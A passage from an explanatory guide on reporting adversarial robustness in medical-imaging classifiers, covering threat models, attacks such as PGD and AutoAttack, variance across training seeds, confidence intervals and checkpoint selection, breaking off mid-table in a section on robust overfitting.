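# Reporting adversarial robustness in medical-imaging papers: repeated training runs, class-wise metrics and the choice of run

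## What a robustness claim states and how it is measured

Adversarial robustness is an image classifier's ability to classify an image correctly after someone has deliberately made small changes to it. It matters in medical imaging because neural networks that match specialists on skin photographs or retinal images can fail on altered copies that look unchanged to a clinician. Papers that propose a defense usually support it with one percentage, the accuracy under attack. That percentage depends on the strength of the attack, the network produced by a particular training run, and which run the researchers chose to report.

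An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation computed to make a model err. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, show one made from a CT slice of a right kidney. They trained an ordinary network to identify the organ in such slices, and it misclassified the perturbed copy. A map of the pixels that drove the network's prediction changed markedly between the two images and looked almost like noise. The same map for a second network, trained to resist such perturbations, stayed on the kidney.

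### The threat model

No network withstands every possible change to an image, so authors have to specify a threat model. It defines what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network.

The most common choice lets the attacker change every pixel by at most a budget ε (epsilon). On images with 256 brightness levels, ε = 4/255 allows a change of up to four levels in either direction. The limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is its largest absolute entry. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), because the true label should stay the same within those limits. These limits were chosen for everyday photographs, so a radiologist would need to judge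 whether a four-level change could obscure a real finding on a mammogram.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the perturbation budget. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. A transfer attack needs even less access, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the target. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, tested all three on an undefended network that sorts eye photographs from the Messidor collection into two classes of diabetic retinopathy. The network classified 71.3% of the clean images correctly. At ε = 4/255, its accuracy was 1.7% under a standard white-box attack, 0.0% under a black-box attack and 27.9% under a transfer attack.

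Some papers report an attack's success rate instead of the model's accuracy under attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) uses a transfer threat model on four medical datasets, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. It defines the success rate as the share of all images that the model misclassifies after the perturbation, which is 100% minus the accuracy under attack. Other papers count only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The transferred attack on the Messidor network has a success rate of 72.1% by the first definition and about 61% by the second, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing papers.

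A high score under any of these threat models supports only a limited claim. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment.

### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Within a threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For a network f and n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ:

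$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

The term after the minimum is 1 when the network's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is taken over all allowed perturbations, separately for each image, so a single perturbation that causes a wrong answer sets that image's score to 0.

Nobody can check every perturbation, and computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. An attack searches for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image. The search can miss one that exists, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier tries to prove, for each image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Certified robustness is the share of test images with such a proof. Counting only the images that also have correct predictions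 gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give both bounds for one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The verified lower bound on robust accuracy is 93.32%, and accuracy under their attack, the upper bound, is 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. The network's developers had reported 96.38%. Bounds this close are rare. Verifiers often prove a lower bound far below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained to be verified, and RobustBench lists only upper bounds.

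Readers can also use the formula to check reported results. A budget of 8/255 includes every perturbation that 4/255 allows, so robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who propose defences, includes this test. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, a one-step attack on the undefended four-class Messidor network leaves 9.2% accuracy at 4/255 and 20.4% at 8/255. Accuracy can rise like this only if the attack misses perturbations that would cause errors, and stronger attacks in the same study reduced accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255.

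### How the attacks search

The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) responds to each pixel, and shifts every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}L(f(x^{t}),y)\right)\right)$$

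Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest value the budget allows. The search starts at the original image or at a random point near it. A restart repeats the search from another random point.

PGD can fail without visible signs. Croce and Hein trace many failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss in training. When a network's predicted class has a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's raw outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction.

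AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The last, Square Attack, ignores gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

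The rescaling-proof loss divides by a difference that involves the network's third-highest output, and the targeted version in AutoAttack also needs the fourth-highest. Many medical tasks have only two classes, and neither loss can be computed for a network with two outputs. Authors who report AutoAttack on a benign-or-malignant task should state what they ran in place of the targeted version.

The main defence uses the same machinery. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and fits the network to them, which amounts to a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

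$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

θ stands for the network's weights. A popular variant, TRADES, adds up the ordinary loss on the clean image and a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the clean and the perturbed copy. Since every training step now contains an attack, the cost climbs. Mouton and colleagues, who used TRADES with ten PGD steps, put it at roughly ten times that of ordinary training, which probably goes a long way to explain why authors are reluctant to train more than once.

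### A trained network and a training method

"This network is robust" and "this training method yields robust networks" are different claims, though authors often conflate them. A training method produces a network f(s) from a random seed s, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of its training images. The first claim is about the robust accuracy of one network f(s), a file of weights that anyone with access can attack. The second is about how robust accuracy is distributed over all the seeds the researchers might have used.

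One training run can support a claim about the trained network, within the limits of the attack and the test set. It gives only one sample of what the training method produces, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs. A hospital that buys a product with frozen weights needs evidence about that particular network, while a research group that wants to retrain the method on its own scans needs evidence about the method, which requires several runs.

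Even careful sources do not always distinguish a training method from a single model trained with it. The RobustBench leaderboard labels its entries "Method", but each row gives the accuracy of one set of trained weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to describing methods because it averages its AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 over three random seeds and gives a standard deviation, such as 44.43% ± 0.24 for a fast form of adversarial training at 8/255.

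### One network behind each number: a MedMNIST example

The kidney slice comes from a study by Mouton and colleagues, which also contains a typical table of results. They adversarially trained the same type of convolutional network on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images, and ran AutoAttack with ε = 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

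| Dataset | Images | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | tissue slides | 76.08 | 57.45 | 18.63 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | chest X-rays | 83.68 | 73.85 | 9.83 |
| OctMNIST | retinal scans | 72.60 | 59.00 | 13.60 |
| OrganSMNIST | abdominal CT | 73.71 | 67.88 | 5.83 |
| BreastMNIST | ultrasound | 74.75 | 64.79 | 9.96 |

Networks with ordinary training scored zero under the same attack, apart from one that classified a single breast image correctly.

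For the ordinary networks, the researchers tried four learning rates, four batch sizes and two limits on training length. They report 32 runs per dataset, which matches the 32 possible combinations, so each combination was run once. For the adversarially trained networks, they reduced the search on some datasets to save computing time and evaluated between 12 and 32 configurations, using validation data to guide the choice. They report no repeated seeds and no measure of spread. Each AutoAttack figure therefore describes a single network, selected from a search over at least 12 configurations.

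Mouton and colleagues wanted to compare networks that rely on fragile image features with networks that do not, and the table is enough for that purpose. The gap between roughly 0% and 57–74% on all five datasets is far too wide for a change of seed to explain. But the table does not show whether a rival method that scored 59% on PathMNIST would keep its lead of about 1.5 points over the reported 57.45% in a second training run.

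### Fixing the attack before comparing runs

Researchers who compare several runs must first fix the attack budget, loss, number of steps, step size, number of restarts and test images. Otherwise, a difference between two runs may only reflect a difference between the attacks. Using the same weak attack on every run is also misleading. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples but never produces false ones, so it overestimates the robust accuracy of every run, and averaging over ten runs does not remove this error.

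Published papers have overstated robust accuracy, sometimes by a wide margin. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from papers on defences and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

A weak attack also overstates robustness more for some networks than for others. The following figures from Dong and colleagues are accuracies on a two-class skin-lesion task at ε = 8/255, for an undefended network and for networks trained with five forms of adversarial training.

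| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.9 | 34.5 | 1.6 |
| PGD-AT | 61.2 | 39.6 | 34.8 |
| TRADES | 62.3 | 33.1 | 18.9 |
| MART | 61.1 | 40.9 | 32.3 |
| MPAdvT | 61.2 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| HAT | 68.6 | 37.5 | 22.3 |

Under FGSM, the undefended network appears slightly more robust than the one trained with TRADES, but under AutoAttack it is 17 points worse. MART also drops from first place to third, although the study does not report the spread over training runs, and gaps of one to three points may be due to chance.

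Because the true worst case cannot be found, a robust accuracy is always relative to the attack used to measure it. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the term as the percentage of test samples classified correctly under the attacks used, and names those attacks. AutoAttack's score, too, is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues discuss a network whose reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack, and to 7.40% when Square Attack was run with thirty restarts instead of the usual one. The warning sign was that Square Attack, which does not use gradients, had been more effective than the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points. Croce and Hein recommend using AutoAttack as a minimal test and adding attacks designed against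 the particular defence.

AutoAttack is also partly random, in its starting points and in the moves of Square Attack. Croce and colleagues repeated the attack with four seeds on four trained networks, keeping the weights fixed. The standard deviations ranged from 0.000 to 0.018 percentage points; one CIFAR-10 network scored 62.82% ± 0.016. Repeated runs of AutoAttack on a fixed, deterministic network therefore give practically the same score. Retraining changes the score more. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.34 percentage points over three seeds at 8/255, though for different networks.

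A "±" in a results table is hard to interpret unless the authors state what they repeated. Croce and Hein report 26.3% with a standard deviation of 0.85 for a defence that makes random choices each time it classifies an image. They evaluated the defence five times to get that figure, so the standard deviation does not measure how much the result would vary with retraining.

### The attacker's best attempt and the defender's best run

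A fair evaluation lets an attacker who fails from one starting point try again from another. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives an example from CIFAR-10. Lengthening a PGD attack to 100 steps reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained network only slightly, from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then added 1,000 random restarts and measured 52.9% accuracy on a subset of 1,000 test images.

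Reporting the lower figure is correct because robust accuracy counts an image only if no allowed perturbation fools the network. With R restarts, an image counts as robust only if all R attempts fail, so the estimate can fall but never rise as R grows. For a deterministic network, it cannot fall below the true robust accuracy, because every successful attack is a real adversarial example. Taking the attacker's best result therefore brings the estimate closer to the true value.

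Evaluators have to select the strongest attack separately for each image, because different attacks fool the network on different images. Using only the attack that is strongest on average misses some of these failures. For one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein, robust accuracy was 35.41% under the strongest single attack and 34.22% when images had to withstand all four.

Classifiers that make random choices are an exception. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that such a classifier, given enough tries, will almost certainly reject even an unaltered image at least once. Repeated attacks would then lower the score by chance alone. The paper's evaluation holds the random noise fixed during each attack. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers.

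Reporting the best score from several training runs lacks the justification that reporting the worst result from several attack restarts has. Robust accuracy contains a minimum over perturbations and no maximum over networks. More restarts bring the estimate for one network down towards a fixed value, whereas more training runs tend to raise the best score even if the method has not changed. Suppose that five runs of a method score 40%, 42%, 43%, 44% and 47% under the same attack. The developers may choose to release the fifth network with its own score, but 47% misdescribes the method, which averaged 43.2% and scored below 47% in four of the five runs.

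## Repeat the training and report the spread

A mean over several training runs is hard to interpret without a measure of how much the runs vary. Published values for this spread vary widely. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 percentage points for one adversarially trained method, but almost 29 points for a set of ordinarily trained networks that were identical except for the seed. Authors therefore can't take a typical value from the literature, and have to measure the spread by retraining their own method on their own images.

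### What a seed changes

A training script draws random numbers at several points, and the seed determines them all. Alajmi, Elnahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Dataset, Multi-Seed Evaluation of Preprocessing Strategies*, trained networks to outline the optic disc in retinal photographs. They report that their seeds changed the initial weights, the shuffling of the training images, and the random flips, rotations and brightness changes of augmentation. Many medical networks start from weights already trained on everyday photographs. The seed then sets the initial weights of only the newly added layers, but it still controls the shuffling and the augmentation.

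Adversarial training adds another source of randomness. During training, *Ignition Phase* (2025) runs a 20-step PGD attack on the images, each time from a random starting point. A new seed therefore gives the network different adversarial examples of the same images.

Two training runs with the same seed may produce different networks unless the authors force the software to use deterministic operations. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order. These differences can grow over thousands of weight updates.

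Repeated runs can keep the same split between training and test images or redraw it each time. Alajmi and colleagues kept their validation images fixed while they changed the seed. *ADAM-Net*, a study of eyelid-gland images, used five seeds and redrew the split for each one. Its standard deviation therefore also reflects which patients ended up in which set, and the paper attributes some large values partly to the small number of cases. Both studies report "mean ± standard deviation over seeds", but their standard deviations don't measure the same variation.

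### Why equal clean accuracy leaves robustness open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why retrained copies of a network can perform alike on an ordinary test and differ elsewhere. It calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many networks that score about equally well on held-out data of the familiar kind. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which of these networks training produces. A fault in the data, such as surgical ink beside most of the cancerous moles, should cause much the same errors in every retrained copy, whereas underspecification gives each copy different weaknesses.

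They trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, each with a different random seed. Mean accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, yet on average two of the networks gave different predictions for about 16% of these images. On heavily pixelated copies, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted which networks would be most accurate on the altered ones.

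The same study includes two medical tests. Ten networks for diabetic retinopathy, which differed only in the random start of their final training stage, varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the unfamiliar camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample did not account for the difference (p = 0.007). Ten networks for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. The evidence for this was weaker, because chance could explain the variation for skin type II (p = 0.29) and, less easily, for type IV (p = 0.03).

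None of these tests used an attacker, but the reasoning carries over. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the network's decision boundary an image falls. Robust accuracy also depends on how far away the boundary is. Let rᵢ(s) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network from seed s misclassify image i, with rᵢ(s) = 0 if the network is already wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f(s))=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[r_i(s)>\varepsilon\right]$$

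Ordinary training optimizes the network to put images on the correct side of the decision boundary but does little to control their distance from it. Two seeds can therefore produce the same clean accuracy and quite different values of rᵢ.

### Ten seeds and a verifier

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how the seed affects certified robustness. They trained ten copies of a small four-layer ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on the MNIST digits, and ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Only the seed differed within each group. They then ran a verifier on the first 100 test images for every network, with a five-minute limit per image.

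Across seeds, the standard deviation of the MNIST networks was 0.057 points for accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness at ε = 0.007. The best and worst seeds were 83 points apart in certified robustness.

| Dataset | ε | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
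| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

Le and Cao stopped each run once test accuracy reached a threshold (99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars), which kept the accuracies close together. This partly explains why they found that certified robustness varied up to 500 times as much as accuracy, so that figure shouldn't be taken as a general ratio.

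The spread between runs also depends heavily on ε. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean MNIST score falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so a seed that moves the decision boundary by even that much can change the score by tens of points. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports consistent results for ordinary and robust MNIST networks with five seeds each. The perturbation size needed to fool them varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed. Small shifts in distance can therefore produce a large spread in the percentage if ε lies where many images are close to failing. At a budget where nearly all images, or almost none, are still classified correctly, networks can differ only a little. The standard deviation at one ε can't be assumed to hold at another,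 so authors who report several budgets need to give the spread at each.

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports a confidence interval, and recorded the largest improvement in each. The improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all below the highest standard deviation on either dataset. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

That doesn't follow from their experiment. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, without encouraging robustness, whereas the surveyed improvements come largely from methods that train or build networks to be certifiable. The spread for one kind of network may be a poor estimate of the spread for the other. The comparison also uses the budget with the largest spread. At the other five budgets for Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 improvements are larger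 than that. For the budget they used, Le and Cao tested whether the true standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points and obtained p = 0.046, but they didn't correct for having picked the largest of six values.

With 100 images, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 5 points. Ten networks that were equally robust over all Mars images, but failed on different ones, could therefore produce much of the spread at those five budgets. The verifier can also run out of time, so some of the variation may come from how hard each network is to verify. Neither sampling error nor timeouts seem likely to account for 28.9 points on MNIST.

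The experiment shows that seeds can make a very large difference for ordinarily trained networks. But showing that the published improvements are noise would require retraining each of the 11 methods with several seeds. Le and Cao's request for confidence intervals is reasonable either way, because readers currently can't tell which improvements would hold across seeds.

### Five adversarially trained runs

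Results from adversarial training look much steadier. In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) used their method to train five networks on CIFAR-100-LT and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD. CIFAR-100-LT is a set of photographs in 100 classes, with ten times as many training images in the most common class as in the rarest. All figures are percentages.

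| Accuracy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all classes | 46.13 | 46.57 | 46.47 | 46.59 | 46.01 | 46.35 | 0.27 |
| PGD, all classes | 22.42 | 22.23 | 22.27 | 22.12 | 22.52 | 22.31 | 0.16 |
| Clean, ten rarest classes | 38.9 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 38.38 | 0.68 |
| PGD, ten rarest classes | 17.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 17.84 | 0.11 |

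The five printed PGD scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, though the paper gives 0.15. Accuracy under attack varied less than clean accuracy here, the opposite of what Le and Cao found. The PGD value is within the range of 0.09 to 0.34 points that *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports over three seeds.

A plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes robustness part of what the network has to learn, so networks that fit the training task equally well can then differ less in robustness. But the studies also use different datasets, budgets and measures, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without adversarial training, using the same ten seeds, and measure the robustness of both groups over a range of budgets.

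Cho and colleagues' five runs cover only their own method and only the PGD evaluation, so they don't show how much the competitors' scores or any AutoAttack scores vary. In the main results, the new method scores 18.73% under AutoAttack and the closest competitor, AWP, scores 18.58%. This difference of 0.15 points is about as large as the standard deviation under PGD. Authors who base a claim on AutoAttack should run it on every trained network, even though it takes longer.

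### An interval for the mean

The five scores can be turned into a confidence interval for the method's mean. With n runs, sample mean x̄ and sample standard deviation s, the 95% interval is

$$\bar{x}\;\pm\;t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for s being estimated from only a few runs. For five runs, t is 2.776. With s = 0.158 before rounding, the half-width is 2.776 × 0.158 / √5 ≈ 0.20, and the interval runs from 22.12% to 22.51%. This interval is for the mean accuracy of this training method on this test set under this attack. The range in which a sixth run would fall is wider.

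With three runs, t rises to 4.303 and the divisor becomes √3, so the same standard deviation would give a half-width of 0.39, about twice as large. The next table shows how quickly the interval narrows with more runs, both for a method with this standard deviation and for a hypothetical method with a standard deviation of 5 points. The last column gives a 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one.

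| Runs | Half-width if s = 0.158 | Half-width if s = 5 | Range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.42 | 44.9 | 0.45 to 32 times s |
| 3 | 0.39 | 12.4 | 0.52 to 6.3 times s |
| 5 | 0.20 | 6.2 | 0.60 to 2.9 times s |
| 10 | 0.11 | 3.6 | 0.69 to 1.8 times s |
| 20 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 0.76 to 1.5 times s |

Two runs are nearly useless for this purpose. Three are better but still leave the standard deviation very uncertain. With only their first three runs, Cho and colleagues would have had a half-width of 0.25, compared with 0.50 for only the last three.

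The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores are roughly normally distributed. The second assumption is doubtful when scores spread over most of the scale, as with the MNIST networks of Le and Cao. For those networks at ε = 0.007, the formula gives 54.3% ± 20.7, which is less informative than the ten individual scores. Printing every score takes one line in an appendix and lets readers check for outliers.

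### Little evidence from medical images

Medical-imaging papers rarely repeat adversarial training. Published standard deviations over seeds for adversarially trained medical image classifiers are hard to find and may not exist. Repeated training is not routine even in studies without an attacker. *Beyond Accuracy* (Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi, 2026) reports that single-run evaluations remain common in glaucoma screening research.

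Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) come closest to addressing spread in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained each of five types of network ten times, on ten different splits of the data, for three kinds of medical image. The results below are for dermoscopy (magnified photographs of skin lesions), with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean (%) | Ordinary training, PGD at ε = 0.1 (%) | Adversarial training, PGD at ε = 1 (%) |
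|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.40 ± 0.95 | 92.63 ± 1.66 | not given |
| ResNet-8 | 95.53 ± 1.02 | 53.30 ± 10.61 | 82.37 |
| ResNet-20 | 95.03 ± 1.16 | 38.17 ± 7.74 | 74.49 |
| ResNet-32 | 95.07 ± 1.48 | 41.83 ± 15.77 | 80.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.20 ± 0.85 | 43.63 ± 14.91 | 74.92 |

With ordinary training, the clean accuracies are close together and steady, while accuracy under attack varies by as much as 15.77 points. This matches the pattern in Le and Cao, although here the data split changed as well. The PGD figures also come from the attack budget with the largest gap between the most and least robust networks. The small CBR-LargeT network leads by far too much for chance variation in training to explain. The three larger ResNets are within 6 points of one another, so their order is not reliable.

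Rodriguez and colleagues give no standard deviations for adversarial training. Their ResNet-8 leads ResNet-50 by about 7 points, and they suggest that simpler networks are likely to be more robust when clean accuracies are similar. A 7-point lead would be beyond doubt if the spread resembled that of Cho and colleagues, but a single pair of runs could easily produce it by chance if the spread resembled that of the ordinarily trained ResNets. Readers cannot tell from the published table which is the case.

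More recent medical studies fill only part of the gap. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on seven MedMNIST datasets with five seeds each (140 runs) and reported means and standard deviations under FGSM and PGD. The networks had ordinary training on only 50 images per class, and both attacks sharply reduced the performance of all four. The PGD score averages results over four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, so it may hide a large spread at one of them. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero warn against treating their standard deviations as a formal measure of uncertainty.

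*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) repeats adversarial training for a network that performs a detection task on CT images. It reports the mean and standard error of attack success rates over five cross-validation folds. Each fold serves once as the test set while the network trains on the rest. Both the training and test images change from run to run, so readers can't separate the variation due to the seed from the variation due to the images.

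The spread may be larger on medical images than on CIFAR-100, because many medical datasets are small. In Alajmi and colleagues' segmentation experiments, which involved no adversarial attacks, results varied most between seeds on the dataset with only 81 training images. It is not yet known whether robust accuracy after adversarial training also varies more on small datasets.

### How many runs, and what to vary

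The number of runs should depend on the size of the effect that authors want to demonstrate. Five per method is a sensible minimum. Five runs are enough to show a 2-point improvement if the standard deviation is 0.2, but far too few if it is 5. Authors can train five networks, calculate the interval, and train more if it is wider than the effect. They should set the maximum number of runs and the target width in advance, because they may otherwise be tempted to stop as soon as the results look favourable.

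Significance tests can also require a minimum number of runs. Alajmi and colleagues point out that an exact two-sided Wilcoxon test, which compares paired results by rank, cannot give p < 0.05 with three seeds. The lowest possible p-value is 0.25 with three pairs and 0.0625 with five, so this test needs at least six pairs.

Every method in a comparison needs its own repeated runs, because one method's standard deviation is no guide to another's. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a paper from outside imaging, compares methods meant to make a model resist harmful retraining, with lower scores being better. With the first seed, RepNoise scored 15.74 and BECON 27.47. Two further seeds gave 44.35 and 36.91 for RepNoise, and 24.61 and 24.57 for BECON. The standard deviation was 14.84 for RepNoise and 1.66 for BECON. A researcher who had repeated only BECON would have concluded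 that seeds hardly mattered and ranked RepNoise first, although BECON did better with both of the other seeds.

Five adversarial training runs take roughly as much compute as fifty ordinary ones, which is a real objection to repeating them. But Mouton and colleagues trained 12 to 32 networks per dataset in their search for good settings, and five fresh runs of the chosen configuration would have added only about 16% to 42% to that number. Researchers with a fixed compute budget could try fewer settings and use the time saved for repeats. The best run from the search shouldn't be one of the five, because it was chosen for its high score.

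What should change between runs depends on the claim. To measure how much a training method's results vary, authors should keep the training, validation and test images fixed and change the seed for everything random in training: initial weights, data order, augmentation and the starting points of the attacks. Fixing the initial weights and changing only the data order would leave out variation that anyone who retrains the network will encounter.

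To support a claim about how the method would do with a different sample of patients, the runs must vary the split as well as the seed. If both change in every run, as in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, their effects cannot be separated. Training with several seeds on each of several splits separates them, and three seeds on each of three splits (nine runs) give at least a rough idea of which effect is larger. The nine runs are not independent samples, however, because the splits reuse the same patients. Cross-validation has the same problem. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their images, so the usual standard error formula can make the result look more certain than it is.

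Repeated runs should differ only in the seed and use the same code. Results from a second implementation are useful evidence, but they shouldn't be counted as additional seeds. *Scoring-Rule Dependence and Sign Instability in Vision–Language Covariate-Shift Monitoring for Camera Sensors* describes a follow-up with five seeds for each of five training settings, four of them adversarial, and only ten passes through the data per run. The follow-up used a slightly different network from the original experiment and failed a check against the original numbers. The paper therefore treats it as a separate experiment and warns against combining the two sets of results.

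### What the figure after ± means

Four different numbers could follow the ± sign in the PGD result of Cho and colleagues, and all of them would be correct.

| Quantity | Formula | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run standard deviation | s | 0.16 |
| Standard error of the mean over runs | s/√n | 0.07 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval over runs | t·s/√n | 0.20 |
| Test-sampling error of one network | √(p(1−p)/N) | 0.42 |

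Here n is the number of runs, N the number of test images (10,000 for CIFAR-100) and p the accuracy as a fraction. The standard deviation measures how much individual networks differ, which matters to someone who plans to train the method once. The standard error measures how precise the estimated mean is, and it shrinks with more runs. If ± 0.07 is a standard error but isn't labelled, readers could take it for the standard deviation and think that the networks vary less than half as much as they do. With the label and the number of runs, readers can convert one figure into the other. The CT study labels its error bars as standard errors over five folds, so multiplying them by √5, or about 2.2, gives the standard deviation.

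The test-sampling error estimates how much one network's score would change with another random set of test images. Here it is more than twice the run-to-run standard deviation. The five networks' scores vary less than this because they were all tested on the same 10,000 images, so their agreement is not evidence that the score would be equally stable on new images.

Medical test sets are often much smaller. At 60% robust accuracy on 300 images, the test-sampling error is 2.8 points and the 95% interval is about ±5.5 points. If several images come from the same patient, the true uncertainty is probably larger, because a network tends to get those images right or wrong together. Training twenty networks instead of five would give a more precise mean for those 300 images, but estimating the method's performance on other patients much more precisely would require more test patients.

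## Choose the checkpoint without looking at the test set

Researchers usually save a network's weights after every epoch (one pass through the training images), so each training run also produces many checkpoints to choose from. In ordinary training the choice rarely matters much, since test accuracy tends to improve until the end. But in adversarial training, robust accuracy on unseen images can peak partway through and then fall by 8 points or more. Researchers therefore need to choose a checkpoint using images outside the test set.

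### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter named this decline robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Their main example is a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. After 100 epochs they divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten. Robust accuracy on the test images rose to 56.8% shortly afterwards, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. It kept rising on the training images, because the network was fitting adversarial examples of those images in ways that no longer helped with new ones.

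They found the same pattern on three other datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The ImageNet figures come from further training a network that other researchers had released.

| Dataset | ε | Robust, peak (%) | Robust, end (%) | Clean, at robust peak (%) | Clean, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
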